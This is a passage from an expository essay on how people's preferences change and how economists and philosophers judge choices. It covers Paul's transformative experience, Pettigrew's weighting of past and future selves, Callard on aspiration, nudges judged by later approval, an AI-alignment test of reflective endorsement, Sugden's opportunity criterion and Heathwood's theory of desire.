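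Once he loves opera, he will not want to go back, because returning to pop would be worth 5(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 5 − 2*w*, which is always less than 9. If *w* is 0.7, he therefore keeps whichever worldview he starts with. Two equally flexible people with the same options could have different tastes for the rest of their lives, each seeing no reason to change.

People can also change by small steps. Suppose an opera lover got an enjoyment of 6 instead of 3 from pop concerts, because he hears more in any music. If Tom became slightly more like an opera lover, he would get more out of the pop concerts he still went to, so his present self would not object. Later versions of Tom could reason the same way until he was close enough to an opera lover to switch to opera. Tom could gradually reach a worldview he would have refused to adopt all at once, because he cannot make his later selves stop halfway.

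In *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Liu (2026) disproved Bernheim and colleagues' conjecture that inflexible people would end up with a pure worldview instead of a mixture. In one of Liu's examples, two worldviews disagree about two activities and agree about a third. We can think of one as centred on work and the other on family.

| | Part-time job | Long hours | Staying at home |
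|---|---|---|---|
| Work worldview | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Family worldview | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A woman with an even mixture of the two worldviews works part-time. If she adopted the pure work worldview, she would work long hours and value them at 1, but she now values them at −1. With weight *w* on her present values and 1 − *w* on the values she would adopt, the change is worth (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*. This is negative when *w* is above 1/2, so she keeps the part-time job indefinitely. Yet if she had started with either pure worldview, she would have kept that one.

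The compromise lasts because the part-time job has exactly the same value under both worldviews. Liu proved that if each activity a person might choose has its highest value under only one worldview, she will eventually approach a pure worldview in any stable pattern of choice. But if the difference in value is tiny, she may first keep the compromise for a very long time. An observer who saw her still working part-time after ten years could not tell whether her worldview had settled.

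All these results require a common scale for different worldviews. Suppose we add 3 to both of Tom's present values, so that opera is worth 5 and pop concerts 8. He still prefers concerts by the same margin, so he would make the same choices. But becoming an opera lover is now worth 9 − 4*w* and staying the same is worth 8, so he should change only if *w* is below 1/4. The zero on an ordinary utility scale is arbitrary, so we cannot tell from what Tom chooses to listen to whether the threshold is 4/7 or 1/4.

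An economist might estimate both the scale and *w* by watching whether Tom takes up new interests, and use the estimates to predict what he will come to like. The estimates would measure how much weight he gives his present self, but not how much he ought to give it.

### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

In his calculation, Tom also assumed that he could put a number on life as an opera lover. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can do this for some of the biggest choices people make. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes her two definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. A first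 taste of durian is usually only epistemically transformative, but Paul thinks that becoming a parent is typically both.

Suppose Ana is thinking about adopting a child. Paul's argument would go roughly like this:

1. To compare expected utilities, Ana must assign a value to being a parent.
2. That value depends heavily on what being a parent would be like for her.
3. She cannot know what it would be like until she is one.
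4. So she cannot assign the value, and cannot choose in the way that decision theory recommends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes many replies. Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy reject the third step, because Ana could learn something about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Paul answers that if Ana learned enough this way, she would already have had the transformative experience. That answer is consistent, but it means parenthood is not transformative for everyone.

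Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa instead deny that Ana needs to know what parenthood is like. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience that nobody can describe. A person could sensibly decide to look. Ana could likewise base her decision on parents' reports of how good their lives are, even if they cannot convey what those lives are like.

Ana would have to be careful about whose reports she used. Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who give birth find it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Ana may similarly be unsure whether the average parent's experience is a good guide to hers.

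Another reply is that the choice may not depend on how the experience feels. In 2018, Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli developed a model in which people weigh several considerations. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.40 to whether her partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to how parenthood would feel. Her partner wants a child, and the financial considerations are evenly balanced. Even if parenthood would feel as bad as possible, having a child scores 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so she can choose without knowing how it would feel. When Reuter and Messerli asked people for their own weights, they rarely gave the feeling enough weight for uncertainty about it to prevent a decision. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give it little weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

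Paul's main objection to relying on other people's reports is that Ana would not be choosing authentically. For Paul, an authentic choice requires Ana to imagine the life she is choosing and value it herself. Paul suggests that Ana ask whether she wants to *discover* what parenthood is like. But Ana can want to discover this without being any better able to imagine it. If a choice based on other parents' reports is inauthentic because she cannot imagine the outcome, then a choice based on wanting to discover it is inauthentic for the same reason.

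Ana's ignorance therefore seems to be a smaller problem than Paul suggests. People often rely on strangers' reports, for example about the side effects of medicines, which are useful though imperfect. The change in Ana's preferences is harder to deal with. Even if she could foresee exactly how parenthood would feel and what she would then want, she would still have to decide whether to go by what she wants now or what she would want later.

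### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person deciding whether to become a parent should use both her present values and her future ones. He treats her future values as uncertain, like the weather. If 40% of parents who used to be like her value parenthood at 2 and 60% at 4, she can use the expected value, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. He then treats her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their utilities.

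Suppose Ana wanted children when she was younger, would rather not have one now, and would be devoted to a child if she adopted one.

| | Weight | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Ana | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Present Ana | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Future Ana, as a parent | 0.3 | 9 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 5.3 | 4.6 |

With these weights, she should adopt. If we raise the weight on her present self to 0.75 and lower the weight on her future self to 0.15, adopting scores 4.4 and not adopting scores 5.2, so she should not adopt.

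Which future self we include also matters. If Ana does not adopt, the devoted parent in the third row will never exist. The older Ana will instead have friends, savings and free evenings, and might value her childless life at 7. Suppose we let each future self judge only the life she would live. With the original weights, not adopting then scores 0.4 + 3.6 + 2.1 = 6.1, which is more than 5.3.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict limits on the weights, but he offers some guidance. Past Ana deserves some weight because present Ana benefits from her sacrifices. A future self deserves more weight the more closely she is connected to present Ana, for example by memories and shared values. A student who despises money should not give much weight to the banker he might become.

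Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which a young Russian socialist will one day inherit an estate and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as no longer existing. Most people would want him to save for his old age, but few would say that he owes the future landowner a say in his decisions. The young man already understands and shares the old man's need for food and warmth, but he rejects the landowner's attachment to his estate.

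Weighting selves by shared values explains this difference well. But it means that the more an experience would change Ana, the less weight her changed self gets. For the most transformative choices, Pettigrew's method would then lead to much the same decisions as the rule of the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who thinks people should simply maximise expected utility by their present preferences. Isaacs's rule can take a future self into account only if the person cares about that self now.

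The averages also depend on putting every self on the same scale. If future Ana scored her options out of 100 instead of 10, her scores would be 90 and 20, and they would determine the result almost by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pettigrew tries to match intervals on the different selves' scales. For example, we could assume that a lost night's sleep has always been equally bad for Ana and adjust each self's scale to match, but new parents often come to value sleep differently.

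Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. But Ana wants to know whether to become a particular future self, and averaging her present preferences with that self's preferences does not obviously answer this.

### Acting on values one only partly understands

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that changes in what a person values often happen gradually over years, rather than through a single decision that a present self makes about a future one. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. The student would not need the class if she already valued the music fully, but she would have no reason to take it if she saw nothing in the music. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that she knows she only partly grasps.

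For now, the student may need to rely on motives she already has. She might promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, or want to please her teacher. But she would feel that the class had failed if that were all she got from it. If she falls asleep during the symphony, she blames herself, not the music. She differs from a merely ambitious person, who might take the same class to impress his clients and already knows exactly what he wants from it.

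On Callard's account, the table of Tom's values is incomplete. The score of 2 represents how much he enjoys opera now, but he may also suspect that there is something in it he cannot yet hear. If so, he already has a reason to take the course, without relying on his future self's preferences. Stigler and Becker would describe him as investing in more of something he already wants, whereas on Callard's view he is partly learning what to want.

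This is also a partial answer to Paul, because Ana can gradually understand more of what parents value before she becomes one. She can look after her brother's children at weekends and notice what she enjoys and what she finds hard. Still, adoption takes effect on a particular day, and she cannot give it up as easily as a student can drop a music class or Tom can stop after three operas.

Trying to value something does not show that it is worth valuing. A cult recruit, like the music student, may believe that he only partly grasps what he is being taught, and blame himself when it bores him. Callard could reply that the student is learning to appreciate something of real value and the recruit is not. That is plausible, but an adviser who says so is judging music and cults as well as people's preferences for them.

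### Approval that a change produces

Someone who does not want to make that judgement might ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, that they should make people better off "as judged by themselves", can be applied this way. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a government that nudges a childless person to adopt. Suppose it nudges Ana, who adopts, loves the child and later says sincerely that she is glad. The nudge meets the standard, even though the government pushed her towards something she did not want and her approval resulted from the push.

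Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates such cases from those in which a nudge helps people get what they already want or overcome a lack of self-control. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the "as judged by themselves" standard has no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy either way. They think directly assessing people's welfare may settle some of these cases.

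Later approval can still be good evidence. Harman discusses the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it", which seems sensible when someone on a sofa is deciding whether to go for a run. The runner's values are the same before and after, and afterwards he knows how the run went. In Pettigrew's version of another of Harman's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and will not wish she had had a different one. She will be glad she did it, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

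Deborah's later approval comes from her attachment to the child, so it does not show that conceiving now was the better choice. Ana's case is less clear. A 2016 survey by Geißler and Laude found that about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood, so becoming a parent does not guarantee approval of it. But Ana would also need to know how people who decided against parenthood feel about their choice. If 80% of parents and 80% of childless people are glad of their choices, their gladness gives her no reason to choose one life over the other. If only 30% of childless people were glad, the parents' approval would be more informative, provided the two groups were alike before they chose.

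One remedy is to require approval both before and after. The nudge to adopt would then fail, because Ana would have objected to it beforehand. A nudge to Deborah to conceive now would also fail. Tom's course would pass if he already wanted to learn to love opera. But the rule gives a person's present self a veto. It would prevent anyone from nudging a bored teenager towards books he would value for the rest of his life, unless he already wanted to read them. Pettigrew does not think this change rescues the test, and looks for a replacement based on his weighted averages. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) also look for a new foundation for nudges that may affect what people prefer.

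Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a formal version of the test that relies on later approval. They are concerned with AI systems that interact with someone for a long time and may change what she wants. Let τ be the whole course of events, including the system's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. The system's way of acting passes the test of reflective endorsement only if

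D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, by the standard of her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the test allows. D is high if she now thinks some readily available alternative would have been better.

Suppose a music app could either turn Tom into an opera lover or leave him as he is. If he comes to love opera, he values it at 9 and concerts at 3, so he does not wish the app had left him alone. If he stays as he is, he values concerts at 5 and opera at 2, so he does not wish the app had changed him. D is zero in both cases. It would also be zero if the app made him care only about counting pebbles and then showed him plenty of pebbles.

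Besides this condition, Kanwal and Tran require changes in people's preferences to be coherent, based on accurate beliefs and free from manipulation, which might rule out the pebbles. Those requirements would not help the app choose between opera and pop, since Tom could come to love opera without any manipulation or false belief.

Kanwal and Tran also describe a more cautious rule, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a way of acting only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. They expect that following this rule would mean doing nothing in many real situations. Under this rule, the app would not play Tom any opera, because he would rather hear a pop song now.

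## The case for counting unevaluated desires

The app could also leave the choice to Tom. If it offered him both opera and pop songs every day, he could act on whichever preference he had at the time, and its designers would not have to decide which one counted. The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of purified preferences, wants economists to judge markets and policies in a similar way, by how well they let people act on whatever preferences they have. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he argues that people can coherently value the freedom to satisfy desires they have never examined.

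### Whether considered preferences exist

Sugden begins with the view he wants to replace, that economists should judge policies by people's considered preferences. On this view, such preferences must remain stable as people gain experience and reflect, a requirement the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986. They must also be coherent when economists describe the options by features that people could plausibly care about.

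Suppose that at 10:00 Jane strongly prefers pasta to chicken for dinner, and at 10:30 she strongly prefers chicken. Unless the time of day matters to her, neither preference shows which dinner she values more, and Gauthier's condition excludes both.

Jane may have no preference that meets this condition. In experiments, people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes switch their choice about a quarter of the time, and irrelevant numbers can change the prices they put on things. Some economists reply that people discover their underlying preferences with practice. Some inconsistencies do fade with experience, but others persist. Sugden asks what economists could still recommend if people often lacked considered preferences, which doesn't require him to show that such preferences never exist.

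### A cold drink

On a hot day, Sugden goes into a shop for a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled, sweet drinks. He is thirsty, but he normally dislikes sweet drinks. Neither feeling is clearly stronger, but he isn't indifferent in the way he would be between two identical cans. He buys one. Suppose that if the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have noticed them but not bought one. Then his preference for the drink is not a considered one, and he may suspect this even as he pays.

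When he thinks it over, he still values having been able to buy the drink. He has therefore considered his judgement about the *freedom* to satisfy his desire, although he has not considered the desire itself. This judgement differs from a second-order desire because he can value the freedom without wanting to want a sweet drink.

A critic might object that wanting something is no reason to have it, so the freedom to satisfy desires as they arise can matter only if it serves some higher value, such as autonomy. Sugden answers that he doesn't have to supply a reason. His approach is contractarian, meaning he looks for arrangements that each citizen can value from her own point of view, not for what is best for society as a whole. It is therefore enough that many people value this freedom and can do so without contradiction. His evidence that they value it is his own reaction and economists'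 long tradition of praising markets for giving customers what they want. This evidence makes the attitude believable but doesn't show how common it is.

### Buying dear and selling cheap

To check that the attitude is coherent, Sugden considers a case in which freedom seems to do a person no good. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and later he can sell it back for £9. People tend to take more risks when they are unhappy, and Joe is equally likely to be happy or unhappy each time he chooses. The ticket seems to him worth more than £11 when he is unhappy and less than £9 when he is happy. If he buys it while unhappy and then cheers up, he sells it back and loses £2 for nothing.

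| Outcome | Utility to unhappy Joe | Utility to happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| never buys | 0 | 0 |
| buys and sells | −1 | −1 |
| buys and keeps | 2 | −2 |

Suppose Joe starts out unhappy. If he is free to buy and sell the ticket, he buys it, and there is an even chance that he will sell it. We can compare this with two cases in which his choices are restricted.

| Arrangement | Expected utility to unhappy Joe | Expected utility to happy Joe | Average |
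|---|---|---|---|
| free to buy and sell | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5 | ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−2) = −1.5 | −0.5 |
| can buy but not sell | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| cannot buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unhappy Joe would like to ban selling, and happy Joe would like to ban buying. Averaging their preferences, as Pettigrew does with changing selves, ranks the free arrangement last, and no other weights would rank it first. Asking Joe which mood he identifies with doesn't help either, because he would have to disown the purchase or the sale.

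Sugden suggests that we stop looking for a single ranking that represents Joe and instead see him as the person who acts over time. He wanted to buy the ticket and bought it, and later he wanted to sell it and sold it. He can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both choices as his own. He values the opportunity to act on whatever preferences he has at the time.

### Comparing menus

The opportunity criterion ranks sets of options rather than individual options. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2022) quotes a simple version from Sugden's later work. In this version, one set offers a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other plus something else she might conceivably want.

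Suppose the cafeteria serves cake and apples on Monday, and cake, apples and soup on Tuesday. Tuesday's menu offers Joe more opportunity, wherever the staff put the cake. If they replaced Tuesday's cake with a salad, that menu would still have more options than Monday's, but the criterion would not rank the two menus, because Joe might want cake.

The 2005 version can compare slightly more. It counts one option as at least as good as another only if every preference the person might have ranks it at least as high. Menu R is then at least as good as menu S if

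for every option s in S, there is an option r in R that is at least as good as s.

By this rule, a menu with the same food at lower prices is better. Adding a stale sandwich to a menu with apples makes no difference if Joe would never prefer the sandwich.

The rule also explains why Joe should be free to sell his ticket. Whatever his mood, being £2 poorer with no ticket is worse than never having bought one. But once he has bought the ticket, he can only keep it or sell it for £9, and he might want to do either. Banning the sale would therefore remove an option he might want, and so would banning the purchase.

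These results depend on which preferences Joe *might* have. As Fumagalli points out, Sugden has conceded that identifying these requires contestable ideas about which preferences are normal or reasonable. But an analyst would have less to judge than someone looking for Joe's purified preferences, because she only has to say what he might want, not which of his wants is right.

A bigger problem is that most policies add some options and remove others. A tax that pays for a park gives people somewhere to walk but leaves them less to spend. Economists could try to measure the number and variety of people's options, but Fumagalli argues that it is hard to say how different two options are without asking what people prefer.

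### People who want fewer options

Ana might be glad if the corner shop stopped selling cigarettes, but by the opportunity criterion she would have lost something. She might also want a box with a timer to lock up her cigarettes until morning. Under the criterion, the chance to do this has no value, because the box only removes options. Sugden accepts that this seems to follow from his view.

Sugden also allows exceptions. Someone who enjoys drinking in moderation might support a law against making serious long-term decisions while drunk, because she has thought about it and disowns the preferences she would have then. He suggests treating a disowned preference as if it belonged to another person. Ana could then disown her craving, which she has examined and rejected, but the man with the cold drink doesn't want to disown anything. The argument therefore supports the freedom to act on unevaluated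 desires much more strongly than the freedom to act on rejected ones.

The economist Christian Schubert objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that people also care about developing themselves, and may want to restrict their future choices to do so. Sugden's ideal is a "responsible" person, who regards her future preferences as her own even if she would not like them now, and does not want to restrict her future choices. Schubert finds this person an unconvincing role model. He thinks people often want constraints that keep their lives coherent, spare them too many choices or protect them from passing emotions. He would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences.

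*Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden's reply to a paper with the same main title, argues that a responsible person can cultivate her tastes. She leaves future decisions to her future self, who may act on a whim, think carefully or follow a taste she has spent years acquiring. Tom could therefore take his opera course. Sugden also doubts that the chance to learn new preferences matters more than the chance to satisfy existing ones. Most people would rather do their weekly shopping at a well-stocked supermarket than at a shop selling a few exotic products they have never tried.

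This deals with learning but not with restraint. Sugden points out that markets are bad at supplying restraint, because firms that sell people constraints compete with firms that sell ways to escape them. Ana can buy the timed box, but the corner shop will sell her another packet while the box is locked. Some constraints work only if the law bans sales that both buyer and seller want at the time. Sugden accepts that some people would choose such constraints, for example against addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he considers these cases exceptional.

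Fumagalli disagrees, citing other researchers to support the claim that people often restrict themselves. Neither gives figures. Schubert cites an experiment in which shoppers were less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 kinds than after seeing six, but Sugden notes that later research did not replicate it and that Amazon and Walmart have succeeded by offering enormous ranges of products. Having too many jams to choose from is also a different problem from being tempted. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students usually agreed to let a consistency axiom choose for them, which shows that people sometimes give up choices willingly. But they were choosing between lotteries, which probably didn't tempt them as cigarettes tempt Ana. Better evidence would show how much people will pay for a constraint they cannot escape, and whether they are still glad of it once it stops them.

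### Feeling in control

Another criticism draws on the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. *Taking psychology seriously* (Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian, 2025) uses the theory to argue that the opportunity criterion is a step in the right direction but insufficient, because people need certain abilities as well as options to feel in control of their actions.

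Sugden had already criticised the theory in *Self-realisation and usefulness* (2023). Deci and Ryan describe a man who is committed to saving for retirement but buys a useless product after seeing an advertisement. They do not count his choice as autonomous, because he would reject it on reflection. Sugden replies that the man saw the advertisement and chose consciously, even though he didn't know how the advertisement affected him. People are constantly influenced in ways they don't notice, Sugden argues, and if that made a choice inauthentic, ordinary human psychology would be alien to the self. He also doubts that people need to unify all their purposes. When he and his wife wash the dishes, he wants the dishes to be clean, without needing to see this as part of realising himself.

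This is a good defence of the cold drink, but a weaker answer to the point about abilities. By the opportunity criterion, ten more electricity tariffs might be an improvement, since one of them could suit somebody, but they would also make the cheapest tariff harder to find for the customers who already fail to find it. Sugden could agree that customers need clear prices without requiring them to examine their desires.

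### Opportunities or preferences

Fumagalli accepts that economists find it hard to work out what people would prefer if they were better informed, but argues that opportunities are no better as a foundation for welfare economics. Some people who know that their preferences are unstable do not value the chance to act on them. The opportunity criterion also gives no guidance on how to share opportunities between people.

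Giving everyone an extra option can also make everyone worse off. Ana and her flatmate each did best by not cleaning, whatever the other did, but both would be better off with a rota that neither could escape. Sugden would not have to call freeing them both from the rota an improvement, because the flatmate's new freedom would take away an option Ana had, a kitchen that they both clean. But Ana would also gain an option, so his criterion does not rank the two arrangements. An economist who uses preferences, by contrast, can say that both women prefer the rota.

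Fumagalli agrees with Hausman that economists can do without an inner rational agent, and adds that people's choices are rarely so inconsistent that nothing can be learned from them. That seems right about the rota and the electricity tariffs, but it helps less with the cold drink, where there may be no informed preference to estimate. An economist who uses the opportunity criterion can still say it is better for the shop to stock the drinks.

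### Being drawn to something

Sugden does not claim that the drink was good for him, but it could have been on the theory Heathwood (2019) defends in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. Heathwood holds that satisfying a person's actual desires makes her life go better, and he rejects most of the restrictions others have proposed. He counts desires whether they are about oneself or other people, first-order or second-order, autonomous or not.

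Heathwood makes only one restriction. He thinks a desire matters to well-being only if the person is genuinely attracted to what they want, for example if they look forward to it with some enthusiasm. This excludes desires in the merely behavioural sense, in which wanting something is being disposed to try to get it, so that anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it.

He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who is longing for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. Gosling goes to see him instead, with a sinking heart. Gosling must have wanted to go in the behavioural sense, since he chose to, but the visit did not attract him at all.

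The distinction also helps with a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense. If satisfying behavioural desires were what mattered, this would be a good month, but he would call it awful. Heathwood can agree, because the man was attracted to smoking but not to abstaining. Quitting may still be best for him overall, since cancer would frustrate many of his later desires and might kill him before he could satisfy others.

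If Heathwood is right, Ana's craving counts even though she rejects it, and her judgement against smoking counts only to the extent that not smoking appeals to her. Watson held nearly the opposite. Heathwood's view also makes welfare harder to measure, because Ana's purchases show what she is disposed to buy, not what attracts her. He replies that a theory of welfare isn't true just because it makes welfare easy to measure.

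One might object that Heathwood excludes too many desires. He argues that if a being plays chess to win but finds nothing appealing and does not mind losing, winning does it no good, just as it did the chess computer Deep Blue no good. That is plausible, but most people who act from duty are not like this being. Gosling might be glad afterwards that he made the visit, and Heathwood could then count it as something that attracted Gosling after all.

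### A guaranteed supply of a drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a difficult case for theories that add up satisfied desires. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire will be neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it will become very painful if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections and their after-effects will also be neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

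If every satisfied desire made a life better in proportion to its strength, the addiction would benefit you every day. Parfit found this implausible. He suggested counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You could then prefer a life without the drug, even though it contained fewer satisfied desires.

Heathwood thinks this solution brings back another problem. Suppose you turn a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You prefer this outcome, but it is hardly the best one for you. Adding up desires explains why, because when you die, you lose everything you would have wanted and got later in life. But adding up desires also made the addiction look like a benefit.

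Heathwood's own answer depends on whether the drug attracts you. If you just find yourself reaching for the needle, like the man in Warren Quinn's example who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, the injections do you no good. If you are drawn to the drug's effects and like them when they come, Heathwood accepts that you benefit, even if you wish you were not addicted. He compares the drug to a new food or hobby that someone has introduced you to, since it does not damage your health or interfere with your life.

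The first part of this answer is convincing. The second changes the case, because Parfit said that the drug's effects were not pleasant. Heathwood believes that being attracted to something while thinking that you have it is a way of taking pleasure in it, so the effects would be pleasant if they attracted you while you felt them. His more surprising claim is therefore about a different, enjoyable drug. He accepts that even this addiction could be bad for you overall if you found it repellent, because each injection would frustrate one desire while satisfying another.

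### Freedom and benefit

Sugden and Heathwood both give weight to desires that nobody has evaluated, but Sugden defends the freedom to act on them, while Heathwood holds that satisfying them is good for the person. A person can have either the freedom or the benefit without the other.

| Case | More opportunity, for Sugden? | A benefit, for Heathwood? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop starts selling cold drinks, and a customer who might have wanted one doesn't buy any | yes | no |
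| Someone gives a thirsty man the drink he longs for, without letting him choose | the criterion does not rank this against having no drink | yes |
| A man becomes able to buy a drug that he feels compelled to take but does not find appealing | yes, unless he has disowned the desire | no |

Even if Ana has not examined her desire for coffee, Sugden would therefore want the shop to sell it to her, and Heathwood would say that drinking it is good for her if it appeals to her.
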